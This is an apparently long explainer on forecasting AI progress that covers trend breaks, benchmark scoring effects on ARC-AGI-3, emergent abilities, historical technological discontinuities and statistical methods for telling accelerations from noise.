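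The estimate from Lindy's Law depends heavily on when the trend began. According to the blog, a trend's age should be counted from its last change of shape, and Epoch AI finds that reasoning models changed the pace on three of four measures around 2024. Under Lindy's Law, a two-year-old trend has a 50% chance of changing again within two years, and that change could as easily be a speed-up as a slowdown. The law is a reasonable guard against announcing a plateau too early, but it contains little information about AI.

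### Are the drivers independent?

All these arguments depend on how closely the drivers are linked. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they all happen or none does, it is 50%. The chance that at least one happens is 87.5% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated.

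Correlation between advances therefore makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. A milestone that needs cheap chips, new algorithms and enough electricity is more likely if the three tend to come together. A trend that needs only one of three possible replacements is more likely to continue if they are independent, because then a single setback can't stop them all.

Independence between drivers also makes the curve smoother. Suppose each of three drivers adds an average of two ECI points a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Together they add an average of six points a year. If the drivers vary independently, a strong year for one partly offsets a weak year for another, and the standard deviation of the total is 2.6 points. If they all rise and fall together, it is 4.5. A record this smooth could equally come from many small, independent advances or from a few drivers that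 all grow steadily.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published the best-known forecast in which every one of several conditions must be met. In 2023, they gave transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They listed ten conditions, including new algorithms, cheap enough computing, good robots, and no derailment by war or regulation. Multiplying their ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

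The product of the ten probabilities can be tiny even if no single step is unlikely. If each probability is 58%, the product is 0.4%. At 68% each it is 2%, at 78% it is 8%, and at 88% it is 28%. Slightly underestimating every step therefore makes the overall forecast far too pessimistic.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make each probability conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so multiplying them is valid even if the conditions aren't independent. But those probabilities are hard to estimate. Someone judging whether the world will build enough chips has to imagine a world that already has the algorithms for transformative AGI and cheap computing to run it on. Investors in that world would be desperate to buy chips. A forecaster can easily adjust too little for this and give a figure closer to today's odds.

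Another objection is that some of the conditions may not be necessary. For example, if capable AI could design good robots itself, robots wouldn't be a separate hurdle. The argument about unlisted drivers applies here too, because a list of conditions leaves out the ways around them.

In the forecast's defence, people who don't write out the steps tend to forget ways a plan can fail. Some links between the conditions also make success less likely. Rapid progress towards AGI could provoke strict regulation, or a conflict over the factories that make the chips. If such links are strong, even multiplying the unconditional probabilities would give a figure that is too high. The method is sound, but its answer depends on ten difficult judgements, and there are good reasons to think that most errors in them shift the result in the same direction, so an estimate under 1% looks too confident.

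### What ties the drivers together

Money is the most obvious link between the drivers of AI progress. The same companies pay for training runs, researchers, reinforcement learning and data out of the same revenue and investment. If investors lost interest, all four would slow at once, and a forecast that treated them as independent would badly underestimate the risk of that happening.

A shared budget also helps explain why new methods have arrived in time to replace old ones. When returns from one method fall, a company can move its money to another, which smooths the curve. Ge and colleagues think that scaling up base models had become prohibitively expensive, and that reasoning then kept progress going. But such a shift works best while the new method is cheap, which is why *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the boost from reinforcement learning will fade.

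The drivers also depend on each other technically. Ge and colleagues point out that reasoning "cannot exist without strong base models". Their equation includes this by multiplying the two parts, but each part follows its own S-curve in time, so a delay to one never delays the other. In practice, a developer that postpones its next base model also postpones the reasoning models it would have built on it.

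Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it to run experiments. A chip shortage would slow the advances already under way and delay the experiments needed to discover their replacements.

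## What produces a jump in capability?

AI scores sometimes jump, even though separate advances can average out into a smooth curve. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small video games. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software, and 99.9% with software that let it remember more between moves. The scoring method alone can produce a jump like this. A real jump in capability can come from one large advance, from several drivers that only work together, or from AI speeding up its own development.

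### A score that leaps while ability climbs

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a set of games played on grids of coloured cells that the AI changes by pressing keys or clicking. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the AI has to discover both by playing. The foundation kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public finished on their first try.

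An AI's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a fairly good human player:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that uses as many actions as the human scores 100%, one that uses twice as many scores 25%, and one that uses four times as many scores 6%. The AI must finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

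Under these rules, scores stay low until an AI is fairly good and then rise quickly. Suppose an AI plays as efficiently as the human whenever it finishes a level, and has the same chance of finishing each level it reaches. If that chance is 20%, its average score in a five-level game is 2%. At 50% the score is 12%, and at 80% it is 46%.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%, remove some of this distortion. In the ECI formula they equal α × (C − D), so if capability grows steadily, a benchmark's log-odds rise in a straight line. The table adds results from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* to the best score at launch. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between moves.

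| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | 6.9 |

On the Standard harness, the score rose by about 7 percentage points a month until July and by 24 a month after that. The log-odds rose at almost the same pace in both periods, by 1.1 a month and then 1.0.

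Astra also showed no jump on Epoch AI's index. It scored 167, which is 17 points higher than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14. At that pace, capability rose by about seven points between March and September, while ARC-AGI-3's log-odds rose by 5.8, which implies an α of about 0.8. With ordinary progress, scores on a benchmark with that α rise from 10% to 90% in about four months.

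That is very steep. The calculation shows only that steady progress could have produced the leap, and AI may also have improved faster at unfamiliar games than at other things. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but also reports that AI models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. If understanding is nearly all or nothing, and many of the games are about equally hard, a small gain in ability could raise the average score a lot.

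### What the harness adds

Astra's two scores on 3 September differ only because of the harness and its settings. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised the score to 38.3%. That is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds, as much as the difference between Opus 5 and Astra on the Standard harness. A forecaster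 who didn't know about the settings could have attributed the gain to a new generation of AI.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the private games, although those scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a large gain. Log-odds are also unreliable near 100%. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower effort, a difference of only 1.3 percentage points but 2.7 in log-odds.

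Even the Standard scores aren't perfectly comparable. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize changed its prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry information forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the later rise.

Developers can also raise a score by training on similar tasks. The foundation suspects this happened with its two older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in their puzzles, although the prompt didn't mention the colours or the name of the test.

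### Are emergent abilities real?

Researchers have argued for years about sudden gains from making models larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored near zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

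Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, so it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. If p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the share of correct digits rises steadily.

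This explains many leaps, but they still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often its answers are fully correct. A forecaster can use the smoother metric to anticipate a leap, but only if someone finds the right metric beforehand.

Later work gives mixed results on how often that is possible. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained copies of the same small model from different random starting points. Only some copies learned a given skill, and the chance of learning it changed gradually with model size. In such cases, forecasters may be able to predict the chance of a jump without knowing which training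 run will produce it.

### One large advance

The improvement in scores on ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest recent case of a single advance making a large difference. The test's coloured-grid puzzles each have their own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models far larger, but the models got little better at these puzzles. Then OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 began to solve them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of March 2026 do poorly on the puzzles without such reasoning, so their greater size wasn't enough.

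Methods other than reasoning also raised scores on this test. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and a 2024 entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle as it came up. Reasoning also had a much larger effect on this test than on AI capabilities in general, where o1 was only about five ECI points ahead of the earlier trend.

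Most inventions don't produce a jump in capability, because people can usually get fairly good results with some of the parts missing. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways, and gunmakers improved them one invention at a time. A jump is more likely if the parts are useless until someone has all of them, or if so few people are working on the problem that one group can make several advances before anyone else notices. The second condition helps explain the sudden arrival of powered flight, but it hardly fits AI, where several rich companies are racing to find even small gains.

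Nuclear weapons fit the first condition better. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that they used a new source of energy, and that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. But the Manhattan Project also cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that physics doesn't entirely explain the suddenness, because the builders also had to scale up the production of uranium and plutonium.

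### Several drivers meeting

AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, is the usual example of a jump produced by several drivers together. It combined a large set of labelled images, graphics processors fast enough to train on them, and a deep convolutional network, a design suited to images. All three already existed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates the image database to 2009 and LeNet, an early convolutional network, to 1998.

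When a result needs all of its drivers, the slowest one holds it back while the others keep improving. Once the last driver is good enough, the accumulated gains of the others appear all at once. In the effective-compute formula, by contrast, a gain in either compute or algorithms has an immediate effect.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested whether AlexNet was really ahead of the trend. It measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

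discontinuity = gain / earlier gain per year − years since the last record

The best error rate in image recognition fell by 2.4 points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet then cut it by 9.4 points to 16.4% in 2012. At the previous year's rate, that drop would have taken about four years, so the result came about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the lead at four years if the trend is linear in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is linear in its reciprocal. All of these are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

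The earlier trend is based on only two contests, so all three figures are uncertain. The ten-year threshold is also strange for a field this young. Getting a result three to six years early matters a great deal to someone planning for the next five years. AlexNet easily counts as a jump if a jump means a gain well above the earlier trend.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows the same mechanism. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Grace calculates that the Wright Flyer of 1903, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds if it had had the range to cross.

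Someone tracking progress in planes could have predicted this jump, but not by extending the record for ocean crossings. The same was true of intercontinental missiles. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. A forecaster who knew how quickly rockets were improving could have predicted that the first one to reach another continent would break the speed record by a wide margin. A driver model can therefore predict some jumps that a series model would miss, as long as the modeller includes the right threshold.

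### Feedback from AI research

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that once AI improves itself, progress should either stall or accelerate explosively. A steady pace in between would require diminishing returns to balance the feedback from self-improvement almost exactly. Paul Christiano answered that AI able to speed up research a little will exist before AI able to speed it up a lot, so progress would become extremely fast without a sudden jump.

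A simple calculation shows why feedback can feel sudden even if Christiano is right. Suppose each gain in capability lets AI produce a further gain r times as large. The total gain is then 1 / (1 − r) times the original. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 5 to 10. At r = 1 the total grows without limit. AI's contribution can therefore rise steadily for a long time with modest results, and then a few more steps can have a dramatic effect.

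In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, probably mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence that feedback already matters. If the finding holds up, the acceleration is a slope change rather than a level shift. Outsiders would still see what looks like a series of level shifts if Anthropic released models no more often than before, because each release would improve on the last by a larger amount.

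### How often have other technologies jumped?

To estimate a base rate for jumps in the history of technology, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) applies the measure used for AlexNet to dozens of trends. The group calls a discontinuity large if it is worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable. Grace's account starts with 37 trends, though the statistics cover 38.

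Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC (height of structures)
- the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship (size of ships)
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 (speed of short messages), which count as two events
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919 (speed of crossing)
- the George Washington Bridge (length of span)
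- the Paris Gun of the First World War (altitude)
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957 (speed of crossing)
- nuclear weapons, in 1945 (explosive power for a given weight)
- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, in 1987 (temperature).

Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one such discontinuity. Discontinuities occurred on average about once per trend every thousand years, but they accounted for 14% of the average trend's progress.

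Many of the records were for one feature of a product rather than its overall usefulness. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Counting smaller and less certain discontinuities, trends in product features averaged 4.6 each across the whole study, compared with 0.7 for the other trends.

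The study gives some reason to expect more jumps on individual AI benchmarks than on the ECI, because a single benchmark is more like a product feature, while the ECI is closer to a measure of overall performance. Neither of the study's two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

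Discontinuities also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise their estimate of the chance of faster progress afterwards.

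The base rate is hard to apply to AI. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities and calls its figures a loose upper bound for similar trends. Much of the older data is poor, and the size of a jump depends on the curve researchers extrapolate. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the earlier ships better.

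The thresholds are also far too high to detect a jump like o1's. At 14 ECI points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be 140 points and a hundred-year one would be 1,400. The gap that o1 opened up was five points, or about ten months of progress at the earlier rate. The study gives good reason to doubt that AI will jump a century ahead of its trend, but it can't show how often to expect jumps the size of o1's.

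### Putting jumps in a forecast

A forecaster can still include jumps by choosing a rate and a size. The simplest assumption is a Poisson process, in which jumps arrive at random but at a constant average rate. With λ jumps a year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−λT)

If jumps occur at an illustrative rate of 0.25 a year, or one every four years on average, and each adds 6 ECI points, the chance of at least one jump in two years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The expected number of jumps in that time is 0.5, so the expected gain is 3 points.

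Adding those 3 points to the existing trend would count the jumps twice, because a slope fitted across past jumps already includes their average contribution. If the ECI rose by 14 points a year over a long period with jumps of this size and frequency, 1.5 points a year came from the jumps and 12.5 from ordinary progress. To model jumps as separate events, a forecaster first has to subtract their average contribution from the slope.

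| Jumps in two years | Chance | Total gain in points | Total gain if jumps count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 25 | 28 |
| 1 | 30% | 31 | 34 |
| 2 | 8% | 37 | 40 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 43 or more | 46 or more |
| Average | | 28 | 31 |

When the calculation is done correctly, the average forecast is still 28 points, the same as the fitted line's, but the spread changes. The most likely result is now 3 points below the line, with a smaller chance of a result well above it. Each jump also brings the date of any later threshold forward by about six months, which can be important.

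The forecast also depends on the period used for the fit. Suppose the forecaster fits the line to only two years of evenly spaced data, with one 6-point jump in the middle. The jump adds 4.5 points a year to the slope, three times its long-run contribution of 1.5. If the fitted slope is 14 points a year, ordinary progress accounts for only 9.5, and the forecast should be 11 after adding 1.5 for the average contribution of future jumps.

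The rate of jumps is the weakest part of the calculation. If a forecaster has seen one jump in four years, the best estimate is 0.25 a year, but a 90% interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.2, so the chance of another jump within two years could be anywhere from 3% to 91%. The calculation also assumes that jumps are independent and leave the slope unchanged, which would be wrong if advances in AI fed back into AI research.

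## How can a change of trend be told from noise?

When a new model scores well above the trend line, the result may be a fluke, a lasting one-time jump or the start of faster progress. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend has changed. Researchers therefore either penalise the extra flexibility or check how well the bent line predicts data it wasn't fitted to.

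### A penalty for bending

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a penalty to tell a change of trend from noise. Its researchers extended the ECI back to December 2021 and kept the 17 models that set a new record score from then to December 2025. They fitted two straight segments that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and chose 8 April 2024 because it gave the smallest squared errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before the break and 15.5 points per year after it.

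They then compared the bent line with a straight one using the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted line. The bent line has two extra parameters, a second slope and the date of the break. With 17 points, they add nearly 6 to the BIC. Its better fit subtracts about 9, so the BIC falls from 50.4 for the straight line to 47.0 for the bent one. Epoch AI converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who had no preference beforehand should now favour the bent line by 5.7 to 1.

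A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests choosing starting odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and updating from there. With a Bayes factor of 5.7, those odds become 1.4 to 1 in favour of the bend, or a probability of 59%. That may still be too high, because the penalty treats the break date like any other parameter, but searching through thousands of dates makes it more likely that random variation will look like a break.

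The size and date of the change are also uncertain. When Epoch AI refitted the lines to resampled data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3x to 3.1x, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't test a curve that steepens gradually, so its analysis couldn't show whether the pace had changed at a particular time or had been rising all along.

### Eight curves, tested on later data

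In its larger study of April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including several of this kind, to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | Can differ between the two groups |
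| Broken line | a + bt, with at most one bend | Changes once, if BIC favours a bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c × ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

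The researchers scored the curves on how well they forecast, not on how well they fitted past data. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. Then they added the next model to the fitted data and repeated this. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months, as a compromise between forecasting a meaningful distance ahead and the short record available. Some of the early fits used only four or five data points.

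To see whether the ranking depended on a few results, they reran the comparison with some observations removed. If another curve beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns, they counted it among the best performers. They also prepared the data in four ways. One version drew a line between successive records and read off a value for every day, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

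Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the other models' line and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no break, and a single straight line predicted it best.

The reasoning split is a series model with one driver added. It can be written as

y = a + bt + r × (c + dt)

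where r is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other. The coefficient d is the change in slope, and c + dt is the gap between the two lines at time t. The driver is only a yes-or-no label, so the formula contains nothing about compute or money and can't predict when developers will invent another such method. It isn't a clean label either. Over the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, spending more compute on answers, and having models write out their reasoning.

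The reasoning label hardly affects today's forecasts, because Epoch AI counts every model since GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. With r always equal to 1, the formula becomes a straight line again, fitted to a shorter record. Hindsight also helped the split win, because Epoch AI included it knowing that reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include it.

Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a score rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 a year for two more. The best-fitting quadratic stays within 1.5 points of this bent line, too small a difference to see in ECI scores with intervals several points wide. If both are extended, they are about 3 points apart six months after the data end and more than 15 points apart after two years, which is over a year of progress even at the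 faster pace. A six-month test can therefore show that progress sped up without showing which curve to extend, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML's trend may be straight because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily go unnoticed. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so they are poor evidence about other capabilities.

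### What an alarm is worth

Epoch AI was looking for a break in the trend that had happened about two years earlier. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues tested how soon they could detect a break as it happened, using simulated data so that they knew when it began. In a typical run, models improved at a steady pace until 2027, when their progress sped up by a chosen factor, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers kept only scores that weren't too close to 0% or 100%.

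The detector had to estimate capabilities from those scores. It then fitted a bent line to the leading models and raised an alarm if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it. When all models sped up and noise was moderate, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

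The detector also gave false alarms in simulations with no acceleration, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

If real accelerations are rare, most alarms from such a detector will be false. Suppose the pace really doubles in 10 of every 100 periods that a forecaster checks, and the detector never misses a doubling. It raises 10 correct alarms. In the other 90 periods it raises 34 false ones, so an alarm has only a 23% chance of being real. In general, if p is the share of periods with a real acceleration and f is the false-alarm rate,

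chance that an alarm is real = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

| Share of periods with a real acceleration | False-alarm rate 14% | False-alarm rate 38% | False-alarm rate 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 27% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 44% | 23% | 17% |
| 1 in 4 | 70% | 47% | 38% |

Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. With four independent checks a year and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 85%. Real checks would share most of their data, so the figure would be lower. If a second, independent detector with the same error rate also raises an alarm, the chance that the change is real rises from 23% to 43%. But the ECI and the time horizon cover many of the same AI models, so alarms on both would raise it by less. Ho and colleagues recommend the detector only as a prompt for further investigation.

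On real data, the detector put the break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. That is an acceleration of 1.95x, just short of the 2x threshold that Ho and colleagues had set, so strictly speaking the detector would not have flagged the change that most of this debate is about.

### What changed in 2024?

The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits a bent line to METR's time horizons, repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the models. The median estimate of the break is late April 2024, and the 5th to 95th percentile range is January 2023 to May 2024. The post points out that April looks too early for reasoning models to have caused the break, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September. Epoch AI dated the break in METR's series to October 2024, with horizons improving about 40% faster afterwards. A commenter on the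 post who had worked on this kind of regression warned that the fitted position of a bend is not robust.

The method partly explains the early date. These analyses fit a line that can bend but not jump, so the line has to steepen before a jump to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's more recent fit has separate lines for reasoning and other models, which were 4.7 points apart when o1-preview came out. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A forecaster should therefore expect to find a bend around April even if reasoning models, which arrived in September, caused the whole change.

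But the same data suggest that progress also sped up among models without reasoning training. GPT-4 Turbo led the index in April 2024, but scored only 1.4 points higher than GPT-4, released 13 months earlier. GPT-4.5, which also had no reasoning training, came out less than 11 months after April 2024 and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo. The average of 6 points a year for such models covers a nearly flat period followed by a fast one. The early scores are uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-4 is more than nine points wide), so this evidence is only suggestive.

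Reinforcement learning could still explain both changes. Developers can use it to train a model on coding problems with checkable answers without first teaching it to reason at length. Commenters on the LessWrong post suspect that Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time. Another suggested cause is cleaner training data.

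Becker doubts that reinforcement learning explains the bend in METR's trend. One of Becker's three alternative explanations is that the tasks most useful to METR for estimating a model's horizon may increasingly resemble the tasks that developers train on. Both need cheap automatic scoring, so their designers end up with similar problems. The measured progress would then be real but cover an ever narrower part of what AI might be asked to do. WeirdML's straight line fits this explanation, which concerns how wide a range of tasks the acceleration covers. Becker accepts that reinforcement learning probably did speed up progress on the kind of tasks METR measures.

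He also suspects that METR's harder tasks favour AI, because some include a scoring function that an AI can call repeatedly as it works. That advantage could have changed the slope of METR's trend, but it wouldn't explain a break in the ECI, which draws on other benchmarks.

His last alternative explanation is luck, because METR's trend rests on so few models. He concedes that luck becomes less plausible as more data come in, and it is now hard to defend for the ECI. A single straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would pass about 11 ECI points above GPT-4 Turbo, the leader in April 2024. By comparison, record-setting models since o1-mini have typically landed within about a point of the trend for that period. A best-fitting straight line would spread the error over more models, but the record would still have a clear bend.

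A real acceleration can also be temporary, as it would be if it came from the early, cheap expansion of reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* mentions Toby Ord's view that the main driver was instead more compute for answering questions. If he is right, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 pace, according to the post. AI speeding up its own development is a less likely cause. Matheus Popst notes in an Alignment Forum comment that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers much.

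### Has the pace changed again?

The ECI trend had apparently not changed by September 2026. Its slope of 14 points a year is close to the 15.5 in the earlier analysis. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models up to June, predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra, released that day, scored 167, which is within that interval.

However, one score this close to the line doesn't rule out a recent change. If the pace had doubled in June, the expected score for 3 September would have been about 168.6, which is inside the interval. By 1 January 2027 it would be 178, above the interval's upper limit of 176.4. A doubling can go undetected for several months, even on a series this regular.

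Tests of hacking skill gave a much stronger signal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded both" trends, but AISI says it is too early to tell whether they mark a new, faster trend.

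That caution is sensible, because two models released close together can show that AI is above the old line but say very little about the new slope. The standard error of a slope is

s / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

where s is the typical distance of a release from the line and t is its release date in years. Record-setting reasoning models on the ECI have scattered by about 1.2 points around their trend and arrived seven or eight weeks apart. If a forecaster fits a new line to only two such releases, the standard error of its slope is about 11 points a year, nearly as large as the 14 that a doubling of pace would add. With three releases it falls to about 6, and with four to below 4. A forecaster therefore needs at least three or four record-setting models, or about four to five months of releases, to tell a doubling of pace from a level shift.

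AISI's measurements are reaching their limit, as METR's have. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. With the limit lifted, AISI can't calculate a horizon. Dropping any single model leaves the pre-Mythos doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model but doesn't address the shortage of long tasks.

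Other evidence suggests that the jump wasn't limited to those tasks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had completed before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and calls the model a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The signal is fainter for METR's broader software tasks, where AISI calculates that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

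### Anthropic's two-part test

Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, covers the ECI trajectory. Notes on the card, also titled *Claude Mythos Preview*, report that the trajectory bends upward, with a slope 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one.

A range that wide is unsurprising when so much depends on one model. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a later statement by Anthropic that its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year, a slope it fitted to eight models. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. If the faster pace began six months before its release, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and if it began only two months before, progress was 3.6 times as fast. Whether the result passes a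 threshold of 2 can therefore depend only on the assumed starting date.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the old line, which Anthropic considered within its normal error. But Mythos Preview had already scored higher, so Opus 4.7 didn't count as a leading model and had no direct effect on the slope calculation. A weakness of considering only record scores is that an ordinary result after a high one can't cancel an apparent change of trend. Comparing the two models isn't entirely fair, though. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes Mythos Preview as a big new base model, and a larger model can produce a level shift without any change in the pace of research.

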